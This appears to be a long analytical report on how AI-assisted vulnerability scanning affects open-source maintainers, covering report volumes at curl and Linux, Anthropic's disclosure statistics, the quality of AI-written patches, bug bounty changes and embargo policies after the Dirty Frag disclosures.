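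This makes little difference to a company scanning its own software, because it pays for both the computing and the labour. In open source, the finder pays for the computing and the maintainers supply the labour, often unpaid. A finder who runs the $315 scan and forwards the results leaves the maintainers with nearly all of the cost, while one who spends more on checking bears a larger share. Prices for capable models have fallen since Contrast ran its test, which makes it cheaper to check findings carefully but also to send unchecked ones.

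Maintainers also have to triage more than once. Contrast ran the simple scanner three times on the same 50,000 lines of code. Only 6 of roughly 35 distinct findings appeared in all three runs, and nearly half appeared in only one. A maintainer who works through one list can therefore expect a partly new one from the next person who runs the same tool.

### Whether curl is typical

The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine in August 2026 that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. That nearly eightfold increase is larger than curl's, but the count includes enquiries and does not show how many reports were valid. In October, OpenSSL's executive director argued in Caswell (2026), *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, that the shortage was now of people rather than findings.

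Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, told Infosecurity Magazine that maintainers began receiving large numbers of relevant findings in spring 2026, about when curl's reports improved. In May, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list almost unmanageable. Stenberg's slides list 27 other projects under the same strain, including Firefox, Django, Python, Wireshark and git.

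The broadest evidence comes from a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers that the Linux Foundation's research arm published in October 2026. The foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* gives the main results. Of the maintainers, 59% reported more contributions since the arrival of generative AI, as did 69% of those in projects with more than 50 contributors. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, were low-quality and AI-generated, and 31% in large projects.

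Large projects have more people to share the reviewing, but Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* reports that 64% of their maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews. Many submissions look clean at first but lack proper tests or do not fit the program's design. Burnout was the leading concern in these projects at 63%, compared with 60% for the quality of contributions, but there were too few respondents for this difference to establish which worries maintainers more.

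Respondents estimated that AI cut the time they spent writing code by about half and the time they spent reviewing it by more than 40%, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. Three in four maintainers used AI to help vet incoming submissions. These savings are compatible with the longer reviews in large projects, since a maintainer can check each change faster and still fall behind if more changes arrive and more of them are poor.

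*Red Hat Funded a Report That Estimates 25% of PRs Are AI Slop* (Rudra, 2026) points out that the survey's 25% figure comes from 111 people's estimates, not a count of pull requests. The organisers recruited respondents through newsletters and social media, including those of Red Hat, which sponsored the work. The Linux Foundation also offered respondents a discount on its training courses. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to take part. There is no matching estimate of how many pull requests were poor before generative AI, so it is unclear how much of the 25% is new.

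It also measured pull requests rather than vulnerability reports, and at curl the two followed different trends. By April 2026 Stenberg was saying that curl had stopped receiving slop security reports. In October the weekly note described a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests of uneven quality, some from people who did not seem to understand the changes their agents had written. In response, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they used AI.

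curl therefore looks typical of prominent projects in how many reports it receives and when the surge began. It is less typical in its ability to deal with them, since it is far better staffed than the millions of projects with a single maintainer. Its findings may also be unusually hard to judge, because decades of testing have removed the obvious flaws. For small projects there is little evidence of any kind. Few of them publish figures, and a survey of people who read Linux Foundation newsletters is unlikely to reach many of their maintainers.

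### What ending bounties changes

Bug bounties made sense when finding a flaw took a skilled person days or weeks, because the money gave people a reason to spend that time on a project's code. When a model can do the search in an afternoon, the same reward encourages people to submit many unchecked findings in the hope that one pays.

Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for clients such as OpenAI and T-Mobile, received more than four times its usual number of submissions during three weeks in March, most of them false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April because of such reports. Google stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to its reward programme for open-source software.

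The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid people to find flaws in open-source projects that could not afford their own rewards, has paused payouts. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that 80% of its money had gone to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them. HackerOne, which runs the programme, said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, lost its rewards as a result. Its team still accepts and triages reports through HackerOne, but it has lost a way to attract skilled finders.

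curl's experience suggests that ending a bounty can reduce slop but does little about accurate reports. The flow dropped after January, when most of it was junk. From March the project received more reports than ever without paying for any of them. Finders evidently had other reasons to report, such as credit, testing their tools or protecting software they use themselves.

The money saved would not pay for much triage either. curl's $86,000 over six years is about $14,300 a year. At Contrast's rate of $72 an hour, that buys roughly 200 hours of an engineer's time, enough to judge 25 to 100 reports if each takes two to eight hours. At one report a day, curl would use up those hours in less than four months.

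## Why fixes lag behind confirmed flaws

Confirmed flaws are accumulating across open source as a whole, although at curl they are usually quick to fix. The fullest public record comes from Anthropic (2026), which searches open-source code with its Claude models and publishes running totals online. By 2 November 2026, it had collected 37,966 candidate findings, reported 5,087 to 680 projects and learned of 629 fixes.

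### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic published its first totals on 22 May. Coopersmith (2026) shared them with the oss-security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* and noted that "disclosed" meant reported to maintainers, not made public. The other May figures below come from Anthropic's 22 May page.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | What the count includes |
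|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 | Findings that outside security firms have examined |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 | Real flaws in the firms' view, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | Confirmed findings sent to maintainers |
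| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 | Findings sent without that review, which may include false positives |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 | The two rows above added together |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer has answered |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | Flaws fixed upstream since the report, whether or not users have installed the fix |

These rows do not track a single group of flaws from start to finish. Most of the reported findings went straight to maintainers, so they are not among the 6,009 that the firms judged valid, but fixes for them count towards the 629. Dividing 629 by 6,009 therefore gives a meaningless percentage. A project can also fix a flaw without answering the report.

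Part of the backlog forms before maintainers are told about the flaws. The firms had judged 4,147 more findings to be valid than Anthropic had reported to maintainers after review. Some of those are duplicates or bugs in code that an attacker cannot normally reach, but Anthropic says many real ones are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. About 28,000 candidates had not been sent to a firm or a maintainer.

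Maintainers are also acknowledging a smaller share of reports, down from 91% in May to 71% in November. In May, Anthropic said maintainers had requested all the reports it sent them directly. By November, it listed such requests as only one of the circumstances in which it reported directly.

### The backlog equation

A backlog of unfixed flaws changes according to a simple sum:

next backlog = present backlog + valid reports − fixes

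Patch capacity is the number of flaws for which projects can release correct fixes in a given time. The backlog of confirmed but unfixed flaws shrinks only when patch capacity exceeds the number of valid reports arriving in that time.

In the 164 days from 22 May to 2 November, Anthropic sent 3,491 reports and learned of 532 fixes, or roughly 21 reports and 3 fixes a day. If every report was valid and Anthropic knew of every fix, the backlog grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of fixing, projects would need almost four years to clear it even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

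Both assumptions are wrong to some degree, and many of the reports are recent. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted about 2,560 findings that had reached maintainers by around the start of September (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). If that count was complete, about half of the reports made by November were still within their 90 days, so it was too early to call them late.

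The older reports are a fairer test. Even if all 629 known fixes were for the 1,596 findings reported by 22 May, 967 of those findings would still have no known fix more than five months later. Anthropic has since withdrawn some reports, but Garrity found fewer than 250 withdrawn or duplicate entries, and excluding them all would still leave over 700.

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that a high- or critical-severity flaw took an average of two weeks to patch. Because that average can only include patched flaws, it omits the slowest cases and is a poor guide to how long a typical report waits for a fix.

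Maintainers seem to fix the dangerous flaws first. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical (14%) and 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). A growing backlog is less alarming when the flaws are minor, and a project may sensibly leave some of those for months. Most direct reports were minor even by the model's own rating, which put only 175 of the first 1,129 at high or critical.

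The direct reports also contain an unknown number of false positives. Excluding all the direct reports leaves 1,395 new reports since May, against 532 fixes of all kinds, so the backlog still grows. But this removes far too much, because most of the OSS Scanner findings at curl were real defects, though rarely vulnerabilities, and ordinary defects also take up maintainers' time.

The number of unrecorded fixes is harder to estimate, because projects often repair a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to find the repair itself by searching with Claude. Anthropic probably misses some of these fixes, but the backlog of reported defects has almost certainly grown, since it could have stayed level only if Anthropic had missed more than five of every six fixes since May. The backlog's true size is uncertain, and it contains far fewer than 4,458 dangerous flaws.

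Anthropic said the low number of patches was partly "a genuine problem", and some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Companies that search their own code do better at patching. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release while testing Mythos Preview, and business customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 in its first three weeks. These companies could assign paid staff and did not have to coordinate with volunteers in another organisation.

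### Doubts about the data

Bruce Schneier (2026) questioned the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. A reader objected that nobody could claim this without the missing data.

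In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity tried to check the totals against the ledger, a public list with one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In June, he counted 27 fixed findings, although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories. He also counted 10 findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without being published. About three months later, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202. Eighteen of the published findings had been fixed before Anthropic reported them.

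Garrity also questioned the share of findings that the firms had confirmed, then 91.4%, because the ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This objection is weaker, since withdrawals do not measure false positives. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry counts as withdrawn if Anthropic retracted it, if it duplicated a known issue, or if someone edited its details and so created a new entry. However, the confirmed share includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer will not fix, so it shows how often the model describes a real defect but not how often a project gains from the report.

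His comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings for which the ledger gave both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. A maintainer who relied on Claude's ratings would interrupt other work for many flaws that could wait.

Anthropic's later notes resolve some of these doubts. Anthropic names a flaw and lists its identifiers only after the disclosure period ends, so the public lists are shorter than the totals. It has also removed duplicates of its own findings, which made November's count of reports lower than October's. Each ledger entry includes a hash computed from the finding's details, which anyone can later use to check that the published version matches. But the hash cannot show that the flaw is real, and the date beside it comes from Anthropic's own records and may predate the hash. The notes do not explain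 the gap between 421 and 202.

### What a correct fix requires

A crash shows where a program failed, which may be far from the mistake that caused it. Meta (2025) divides the repair of a crash into reading the record of which functions were running, finding the root cause, changing the code and verifying the result. Stopping the crash is often easier than correcting its cause. If a program miscalculates a length by one and writes past the end of its memory, allocating a larger block will stop the crash, but the wrong length may still cause errors elsewhere.

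The developer then has to look for the same mistake in related code. Gatti tested five models on twenty real vulnerabilities and describes a convincing patch that fixed one branch of the logic but left the flaw in another. A fix can also introduce a new flaw, as later happened in Linux.

The next step is testing. A regression test repeats the original attack to catch the flaw if it returns, and the project's other tests check that ordinary features still work. All these tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standard for handling vulnerabilities, argues in Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026) that this work moves at a human pace even when AI supplies the patch, because people still have to confirm that the patch doesn't break the program or its compatibility with other programs.

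Someone must then backport the fix to each older version still in use, where the surrounding code may differ. AI seems to speed this up. The security company Trail of Bits says that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, cut its time for each backport from days to hours, with people reviewing the results. Finally, the project has to publish a release. In GitHub and Microsoft's pilot, only about a quarter of the completed fixes had been released.

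### How well AI writes patches

The AI Cyber Challenge gave its teams a strong incentive to repair flaws. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* explains that a patch earned six points and a discovery earned two. By DARPA's count, the seven systems in the 2025 final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. Google's early work on patching crashes with language models had a fix rate of 15%, though on a different set of bugs.

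Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) later tested ordinary coding agents on the same kind of task, using ten combinations of model and agent software on 63 crashes from the final. Each agent received the code, an input that triggered the crash and the crash log, and had three attempts. A patch passed if the program compiled, its existing tests succeeded and the crash no longer occurred. The researchers then manually reviewed all 630 final patches.

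The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%), compared with 33 for an agent from 2025. But about a fifth of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, and about two fifths for the weakest combination. Across all ten combinations, 145 patches passed but were wrong. The most common fault, in 55 cases, was a change to the program's normal behaviour, such as an early exit that skipped necessary work. Another 38 fixed the symptom but not the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak.

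The researchers could reduce these errors but not eliminate them. When another model chose among patches from three different agents, without knowing which were correct, it generally did at least as well as the best single agent. Adding more candidates helped little. The choice of model mattered more than the software around it. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared fixed workflows, single agents, teams of agents and general-purpose coding agents, and likewise found that the general-purpose agents did best overall. Elaborate systems designed only for patching may therefore not be worth the effort.

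Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, on planted flaws and with models available in February. Newer models should do better, but the agents started with a working reproducer, which many reports lack.

*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), from the password-manager company 1Password, reports worse results. The company's researchers asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six recent flaws whose fixes spanned several files, functions or code paths. Of 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly, 20.1% fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour, and 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. The share of clean fixes was 31% when prompts contained only correct information and 15% when they deliberately included wrong information about the cause or the fix.

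In one of the six, the program passed a user's text to a component that could run it as code. Both models often tried to neutralise dangerous characters in the text, but an attacker might find characters that the patch had missed, so the proper repair was to replace the component with a restricted one.

1Password's percentages are imprecise. flyingpenguin's polemical blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) highlighted limits the researchers had reported in their own paper. The models being tested also graded the patches, and their grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, 248 patches reproduced an error in the maintainers' original fix, and the graders noticed the error in only 24 of them. That suggests the true share of clean fixes is lower than 26%.

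The six flaws were chosen for their difficulty, and the study did not measure how often people would have repaired them correctly at the first attempt. Linux's own maintainers failed at theirs. Trail of Bits says the benchmark misrepresents AI patching, and 1Password now accepts that the benchmark's constraints may have held the models back. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* concludes that AI can still help to repair flaws at scale if skilled engineers who know the code supervise it.

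Human reviewers also disagree about patches. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes for ordinary bugs. The maintainers would not have merged many of the fixes that passed the tests, but they also approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. A raw rejection rate therefore makes AI patches look worse than they are, unless researchers adjust it, as METR did, for how often reviewers reject accepted human changes.

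For now, the evidence supports using AI only for first drafts of patches, despite the low rollback rate at OpenAI's Defense Factory. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that benchmark scores often fail to distinguish patches that stop a crash from patches that fix the bug.

Google's CodeMender is an example of a cautious patching service. In July 2026 Google connected it to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, which has run since 2016. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), CodeMender receives the details of a crash, explores several possible causes in parallel and writes a patch. It checks that the program compiles, the crash is gone and the functional tests still pass. During the trial period, Google's engineers also review each patch before a maintainer sees it.

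Projects can opt out, and Google sends nothing to those that restrict AI-written code. The service covers only memory errors in C and C++ that a fuzzer has already confirmed. An automatic check is most useful in these cases, but Team Atlanta's results show that a patch can pass one and still be wrong.

### Reports that arrive with a fix

Patch the Planet, which OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched in June 2026, applies the same idea with more human labour. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), each engagement begins with a conversation about what the project needs. Engineers then search the code with OpenAI's models, reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, correct the severity rating and write a patch in the form the maintainers prefer. The maintainers then decide what to accept.

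Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that the initiative's first week covered 19 projects and produced 64 pull requests, 37 of which maintainers had merged. Some of these added tests or features rather than repairing a vulnerability. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes of their own within hours of a private report.

By early November, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 potential bugs in 72 codebases. Its engineers had written fixes for 679, and maintainers had merged 472 of them. About a week earlier, the totals were 2,036 reports and 466 merged fixes, so even with Trail of Bits writing fixes, reports were growing about three times as fast as merged fixes. Some of the unfixed reports need no patch, because the total includes reports that maintainers closed during triage.

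| Effort | What maintainers receive | Reports | Known fixes | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2 November | A report, in most cases without outside review | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet, early November | A checked report, with a patch for about a third | 2,055 | 472 merged | 23% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot, 15 November | A checked report with a proposed fix | 99 | 55 | 56% |

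The share fixed rises with the amount of help, but these efforts differ in too many other ways to credit the patches alone. GitHub and Microsoft's six projects already had security funding. Patch the Planet works with projects that agree to take part, while Anthropic writes to hundreds that may not have asked to be contacted. Google's Big Sleep is a counterexample, since maintainers have fixed nearly all of its 87 listed flaws. Those reports were few and spread over a long period, so sending fewer reports at a time seems to help at least as much as attaching a patch.

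Patches also need review, and a large batch can take up all of a maintainer's available time even when every patch is good. One maintainer praised the accuracy of Trail of Bits' findings and added that it would "take us a while to get through them all".

### FFmpeg's dispute with Google

Google's Big Sleep had already set off an argument over who should write the fixes. FFmpeg is a free library for reading and converting video, maintained largely by volunteers and used in browsers, media players and streaming services, including Google's. In 2025 Big Sleep found a memory error in FFmpeg's decoder for a LucasArts video format used in a 1995 *Star Wars* game. The volunteers fixed it, but complained publicly that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find flaws in hobbyists' code and leaving the hobbyists to repair them. They wanted Google to send patches or money with its reports.

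Google's publication rules added to the resentment. Maintainers had 90 days to fix a flaw. Under a policy Google began testing in July 2025, it would also publicly name the affected product within a week of reporting the flaw. The announcement included no technical details, but outsiders could see that the 90 days had begun.

Google's defenders replied that the flaw was real regardless of who found it. FFmpeg recognises formats automatically, so an attacker could send a file in the old format to someone who had never heard of the game. Reporting a flaw privately doesn't create a duty to fix it, and requiring finders to supply a patch might lead some to keep quiet or to publish without warning.

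Both sides have a point, but the more bugs a finder reports, the stronger the case for sending patches too. Someone who finds one bug by chance helps the project just by reporting it. A company that searches thousands of projects by machine decides how much work maintainers receive and when, profits from the software, and can afford engineers to do part of the repair. Maintainers still have to check each patch and look after the code afterwards. Even so, by connecting CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, Google moved towards what the volunteers had asked for, at least for memory errors that its fuzzers find.

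### Less code to defend

Some copies of FFmpeg may not need to read the old game format at all. A project can delete a feature that hardly anyone uses, or leave it out unless someone enables it when building the software. Google's Chrome browser, for example, includes only a small selection of FFmpeg's decoders. Removing code resolves current reports about it and prevents future ones, so it reduces the inflow in the backlog equation while using little patch capacity.

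Removing a feature hurts the few users who still depend on it, such as archivists with old video files, and maintainers often do not know who they are. Switching it off by default is gentler because those users can turn it back on. Neither step protects people who stay on older versions.

Projects can also reduce the inflow by using memory-safe languages such as Rust. These normally stop a program from reading or writing outside a block of memory, or from using a block after releasing it, whereas C leaves this to the programmer. The benefit depends on the project's code. A memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 (17%) of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed in 2026. By contrast, about two thirds of the 95 CVE records that Anthropic had listed by November describe memory errors of these kinds.

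The two samples are very different. curl has had decades of testing that is especially good at finding memory errors. Anthropic's list includes many C and C++ programs that decode complicated files or network traffic, such as LibreOffice, Wireshark and FreeRDP. Memory errors are also the easiest kind for an agent to confirm.

Rewriting an old program is slow and can introduce new mistakes in its logic. The curl project spent several years on optional support for Hyper, an HTTP library written in Rust, and removed it in early 2025 because too few users and developers wanted it. Writing new code in a memory-safe language is easier to sustain. Google did this in Android while leaving most of the old code in place, and reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

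Some memory errors remain even in Rust code, because the language lets programmers switch off its checks in marked sections where they need direct control of the hardware or memory. One high-severity flaw on Anthropic's list allowed out-of-bounds memory access in Firecracker, Amazon's Rust-based software for running virtual machines.

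## Secrecy and deadlines when many people find the same flaw

The longer a fix takes, the longer the finder and the maintainers have to keep the flaw secret. This secrecy, called an embargo, protects users only until an attacker finds the flaw independently, so it works only while rediscovery is rare.

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often different people independently find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined a private collection of about 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a collection in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, looked for duplicates among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software such as Firefox, Chrome and Android, and found that 15% to 20% were independently discovered again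 within a year. For Android alone, the share reached 20% within 90 days.

The estimates differ partly because RAND compared a private collection with public flaws, while Herr and colleagues counted repeated reports about heavily searched software. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet. On either estimate, most flaws stayed secret through a 90-day embargo. A rate of 5.7% a year is about 1.4% in 90 days, and even at Android's rate, four out of five flaws stayed secret that long.

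### How long a secret lasts

Suppose that n people are searching the same code, and that each has the same small chance r per day of finding a particular flaw. The probability that one of them has not found it after T days is exp(−rT). If they search independently, the probability that none of them has found it is n such terms multiplied together:

probability that the secret survives = exp(−n × r × T)

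If each searcher has a 1% chance of finding the flaw over 90 days, r × T is about 0.01. With 100 searchers the exponent is −1, so the secret has a 37% chance of lasting the full 90 days. The table keeps r fixed and varies the number of searchers and the length of time.

| Length of embargo | 10 searchers | 100 searchers | 1,000 searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 99% | 93% | 46% |
| 14 days | 98% | 86% | 21% |
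| 30 days | 97% | 72% | 4% |
| 45 days | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90 days | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |

Only the product of the three numbers matters, so a project can offset ten times as many searchers by cutting the embargo to a tenth of its length. AI raises n because people with little training can now search, and it raises r because each searcher can cover more code.

The formula treats every rediscovery as the end of the secret, but many finders report the flaw privately and tell nobody else. If only 10 of the 100 searchers would misuse the flaw, there is a 90% chance that none of them finds it within 90 days. Maintainers do not know how many hostile searchers there are, but when a second report of the same flaw arrives, they can infer that it is easier to find than they had assumed.

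The formula also assumes that searchers work independently, but people who use the same tools do not. Suppose that 100 people run the same scanner, which can detect only 2% of flaws and gives each person a 50% chance of finding any one of those. Each person's average chance per flaw is still 1%, but at least one person will almost certainly find any given flaw in that 2%, and nobody will find the rest.

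However, an embargoed flaw differs from a random one because somebody has just found it. If the finder used the shared scanner, the flaw must be among the 2%, and each of the other 99 people has a 50% chance of finding it too. Also, r jumps when a company releases a better model, because many people run it on the same popular projects in the same week.

Contrast Security's repeated scans showed that the same tool does not always produce the same results. This offers some protection against casual searchers finding an undisclosed flaw, but a determined searcher can run the scanner again.

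### Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

Three related flaws in the Linux kernel show how quickly a secret can now come out. Each let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* reports that the security company Theori found Copy Fail with its AI tool, Xint Code, in about an hour of scanning after a single prompt. The flaw had been in the kernel since 2017. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, then found Dirty Frag, a pair of similar flaws in the kernel's networking code. A group called V12 published Fragnesia a week later.

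The sequence below draws mainly on InfoQ, Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) and the security company Reconix.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could know of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori reports Copy Fail privately | Theori and the kernel's security team |
| 1 April | Developers add the fix to the main kernel code | Anyone who reads the change and understands it |
| 29 April | Theori publishes Copy Fail. Kim privately reports one half of Dirty Frag and posts a patch to a public list | Everyone, for Copy Fail. Kim, the security team and attentive readers of the list, for Dirty Frag |
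| 30 April | Kim reports the other half and posts a patch. Nine hours later, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reports the same flaw | At least two finders and the security team |
| 4 May | Chen posts the patch that developers eventually adopt | The same people, and readers of the list |
| 5 May | Steffen Klassert, a maintainer, adds it to the public networking code | Anyone who reads the change and understands it |
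| 7 May | Kim tells the Linux distributors, under an embargo until 12 May. An outsider publishes an attack on one half, and Kim then publishes everything | Everyone |
| 13 May | V12 publishes Fragnesia | Everyone |

Kim posted the patches on the public mailing list where the kernel's networking developers review changes, but kept the explanation of their importance private. Brad Spengler, a Linux security developer, then said publicly that Klassert's change fixed a flaw of the same class as Copy Fail. A programmer known as SiCk read the change, recognised the flaw and built a working attack (*Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk, 2026).

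Copy Fail's fix had been public for four weeks before Theori explained the flaw, and apparently nobody published an attack in that time. By May, anyone following Linux security knew what such a flaw looked like, and Dirty Frag's fix revealed the flaw in about two days. Reconix dates Klassert's change to 7 May, which would make the interval shorter, but Kim gives 5 May.

### Whether anyone broke the embargo

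Kim wrote that an unrelated third party had broken the embargo. SiCk replied that the attack came from the public fix and that nobody inside the embargo had supplied information. Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure* quotes SiCk as saying, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into." Sam James (2026), a developer of the Gentoo distribution, accepted this account on the oss-security list and said it showed how quickly people now turn fixes into attacks.

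SiCk's message covers only SiCk's own code, and The Record's *Dirty Frag* reported that nobody knew who Kim's third party was. But there is no evidence of a leak from inside. On Hacker News, where john_strinlai posted Kim's timeline, another commenter argued that the kernel developers had ended the secrecy themselves by publishing the fix. The distributors' list normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is public, so the argument is strong for the half of Dirty Frag that Klassert had fixed.

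The other half still had no fix. Kim and the distributors had agreed in advance that if a third party published an attack, Kim would publish everything, and the distribution maintainers asked Kim to go ahead. Administrators could then switch off all the affected components at once, and AlmaLinux and Ubuntu released patches or workarounds by 8 May. But publishing everything also exposed a flaw that the outsider's attack had not used, and the kernel developers did not fix it until 10 May.

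### Whether one fix exposed the next flaw

Kim said that Klassert's fix of 5 May had accidentally made Fragnesia reachable, so kernels were vulnerable to it for only about nine days. V12 said that Fragnesia affected every version that Dirty Frag did, which would make the flaw years old. Jan Schaumann (2026) asked on oss-security which account was correct. Kim was more specific, naming the change responsible, but the exchange did not settle the question. The obvious way to settle it would be to test Fragnesia on a kernel from just before 5 May.

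If Kim is right, the first fix briefly exposed administrators who installed it promptly to a new flaw. Public review on the networking list did not prevent this, though some reviewers may not have known the security reason for the patch.

Schaumann also objected that V12 seemed to have put its attack on GitHub without warning the kernel team or the distributors, apparently to promote an AI service for finding flaws. Further variants followed. On 21 May, Kim announced in a message, *Linux kernel* (Kim, 2026), that the networking developers had merged the fifth version of a patch fixing the other publicly disclosed variants.

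### Linux treats AI-found flaws as public

On the day Theori published Copy Fail, members of the oss-security mailing list were already debating whether to treat any flaw found with a language model as public knowledge. Willy Tarreau (2026), a longtime kernel maintainer, was increasingly treating such flaws that way, removing unnecessary details from the descriptions of fixes, merging the fixes and issuing releases without waiting. Tarreau thought the strength of the model mattered little, since a determined attacker could run a small one repeatedly until it found the same flaw.

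Jeremy Stanley (2026) summarised the counter-argument that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying others could easily repeat a search amounts to saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw. Stanley still planned to keep advising colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes, and urged them to be careful about using shared AI services to write advisories or fixes for secret flaws.

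Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* cites Tarreau's estimate that reports to the Linux kernel's private security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day over two years. Most were sound, but many were duplicates.

In mid-May the Linux kernel project adopted a new rule that Tarreau drafted, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Under the kernel's *Security bugs*, anyone who used AI to identify a bug should treat it as public, because several researchers tend to report such bugs at once, "often on the same day". The reporter should mention that a reproducer exists but send it only to maintainers who ask. Private reports are for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and threaten many users, and for cases where the reporter is unsure.

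Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, explained the reasons in a message reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). Developers were spending their time forwarding reports and telling people that somebody had fixed the bug weeks earlier. A private list made the duplication worse because finders could not see each other's reports. Torvalds considered AI-found bugs "pretty much by definition not secret" and asked finders to add something of their own, such as a patch.

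Public handling also lets more developers examine a fix. According to the kernel's documentation, small private groups are more likely to overlook legitimate uses of the code and have fewer ways to test a change. Developers release fixes for publicly known bugs immediately. They can delay a finished fix for a secret bug by up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only to allow for testing and large coordinated updates.

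The rule is weak because it depends on how someone found a flaw and ignores how hard the flaw is to find. "AI assistance" covers both an afternoon with a cheap public model and months of expert work with one that few people can use. The security team bases the rule on its own experience and gives no figures. That experience may make duplicates seem more common than they are, since they are more noticeable than flaws that only one person reports. Withholding the reproducer protects users less than it once did, since agents can often write one from a description.

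The documentation is not fully consistent either. One passage is written as if the report will go to a public list, while another instructs AI assistants to prepare the patch for the list but address the report to the maintainers alone. Under the second passage, the fix is public and the explanation is private, much as with Dirty Frag.

### curl sorts reports by severity

Since 26 October 2026, curl has kept only high and critical severity flaws private. Stenberg described the policy in *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts published with it. If a finder sends a less severe flaw to the private tracker, the team closes the report and asks for a new one on curl's public GitHub page. Over the last few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high.

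A maintainer labels each public report as awaiting assessment, and anyone may comment on whether it is a vulnerability and how serious it is. The team merges a fix as soon as it works but does not publish the CVE record until the release that contains the fix. Until then, anyone can read the details on GitHub, but security tools do not pick them up.

The team adopted the policy because of its workload. Stenberg admits that publicity does not reduce the work on each report, but he hopes more people will share that work. Public review may also produce better fixes. After each curl release, many researchers use AI to look for gaps in the new fixes and similar mistakes in nearby code, and Stenberg would rather they did this before the release. Distributors can prepare their updates earlier too.

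Stenberg acknowledges that this puts users at more risk, because attackers have slightly longer to exploit a flaw. Most curl releases are eight weeks apart, so a flaw reported just after one could be public for nearly that long before an official version fixes it. curl already merged such fixes early, but quietly, so attackers had to work out which changes fixed security flaws.

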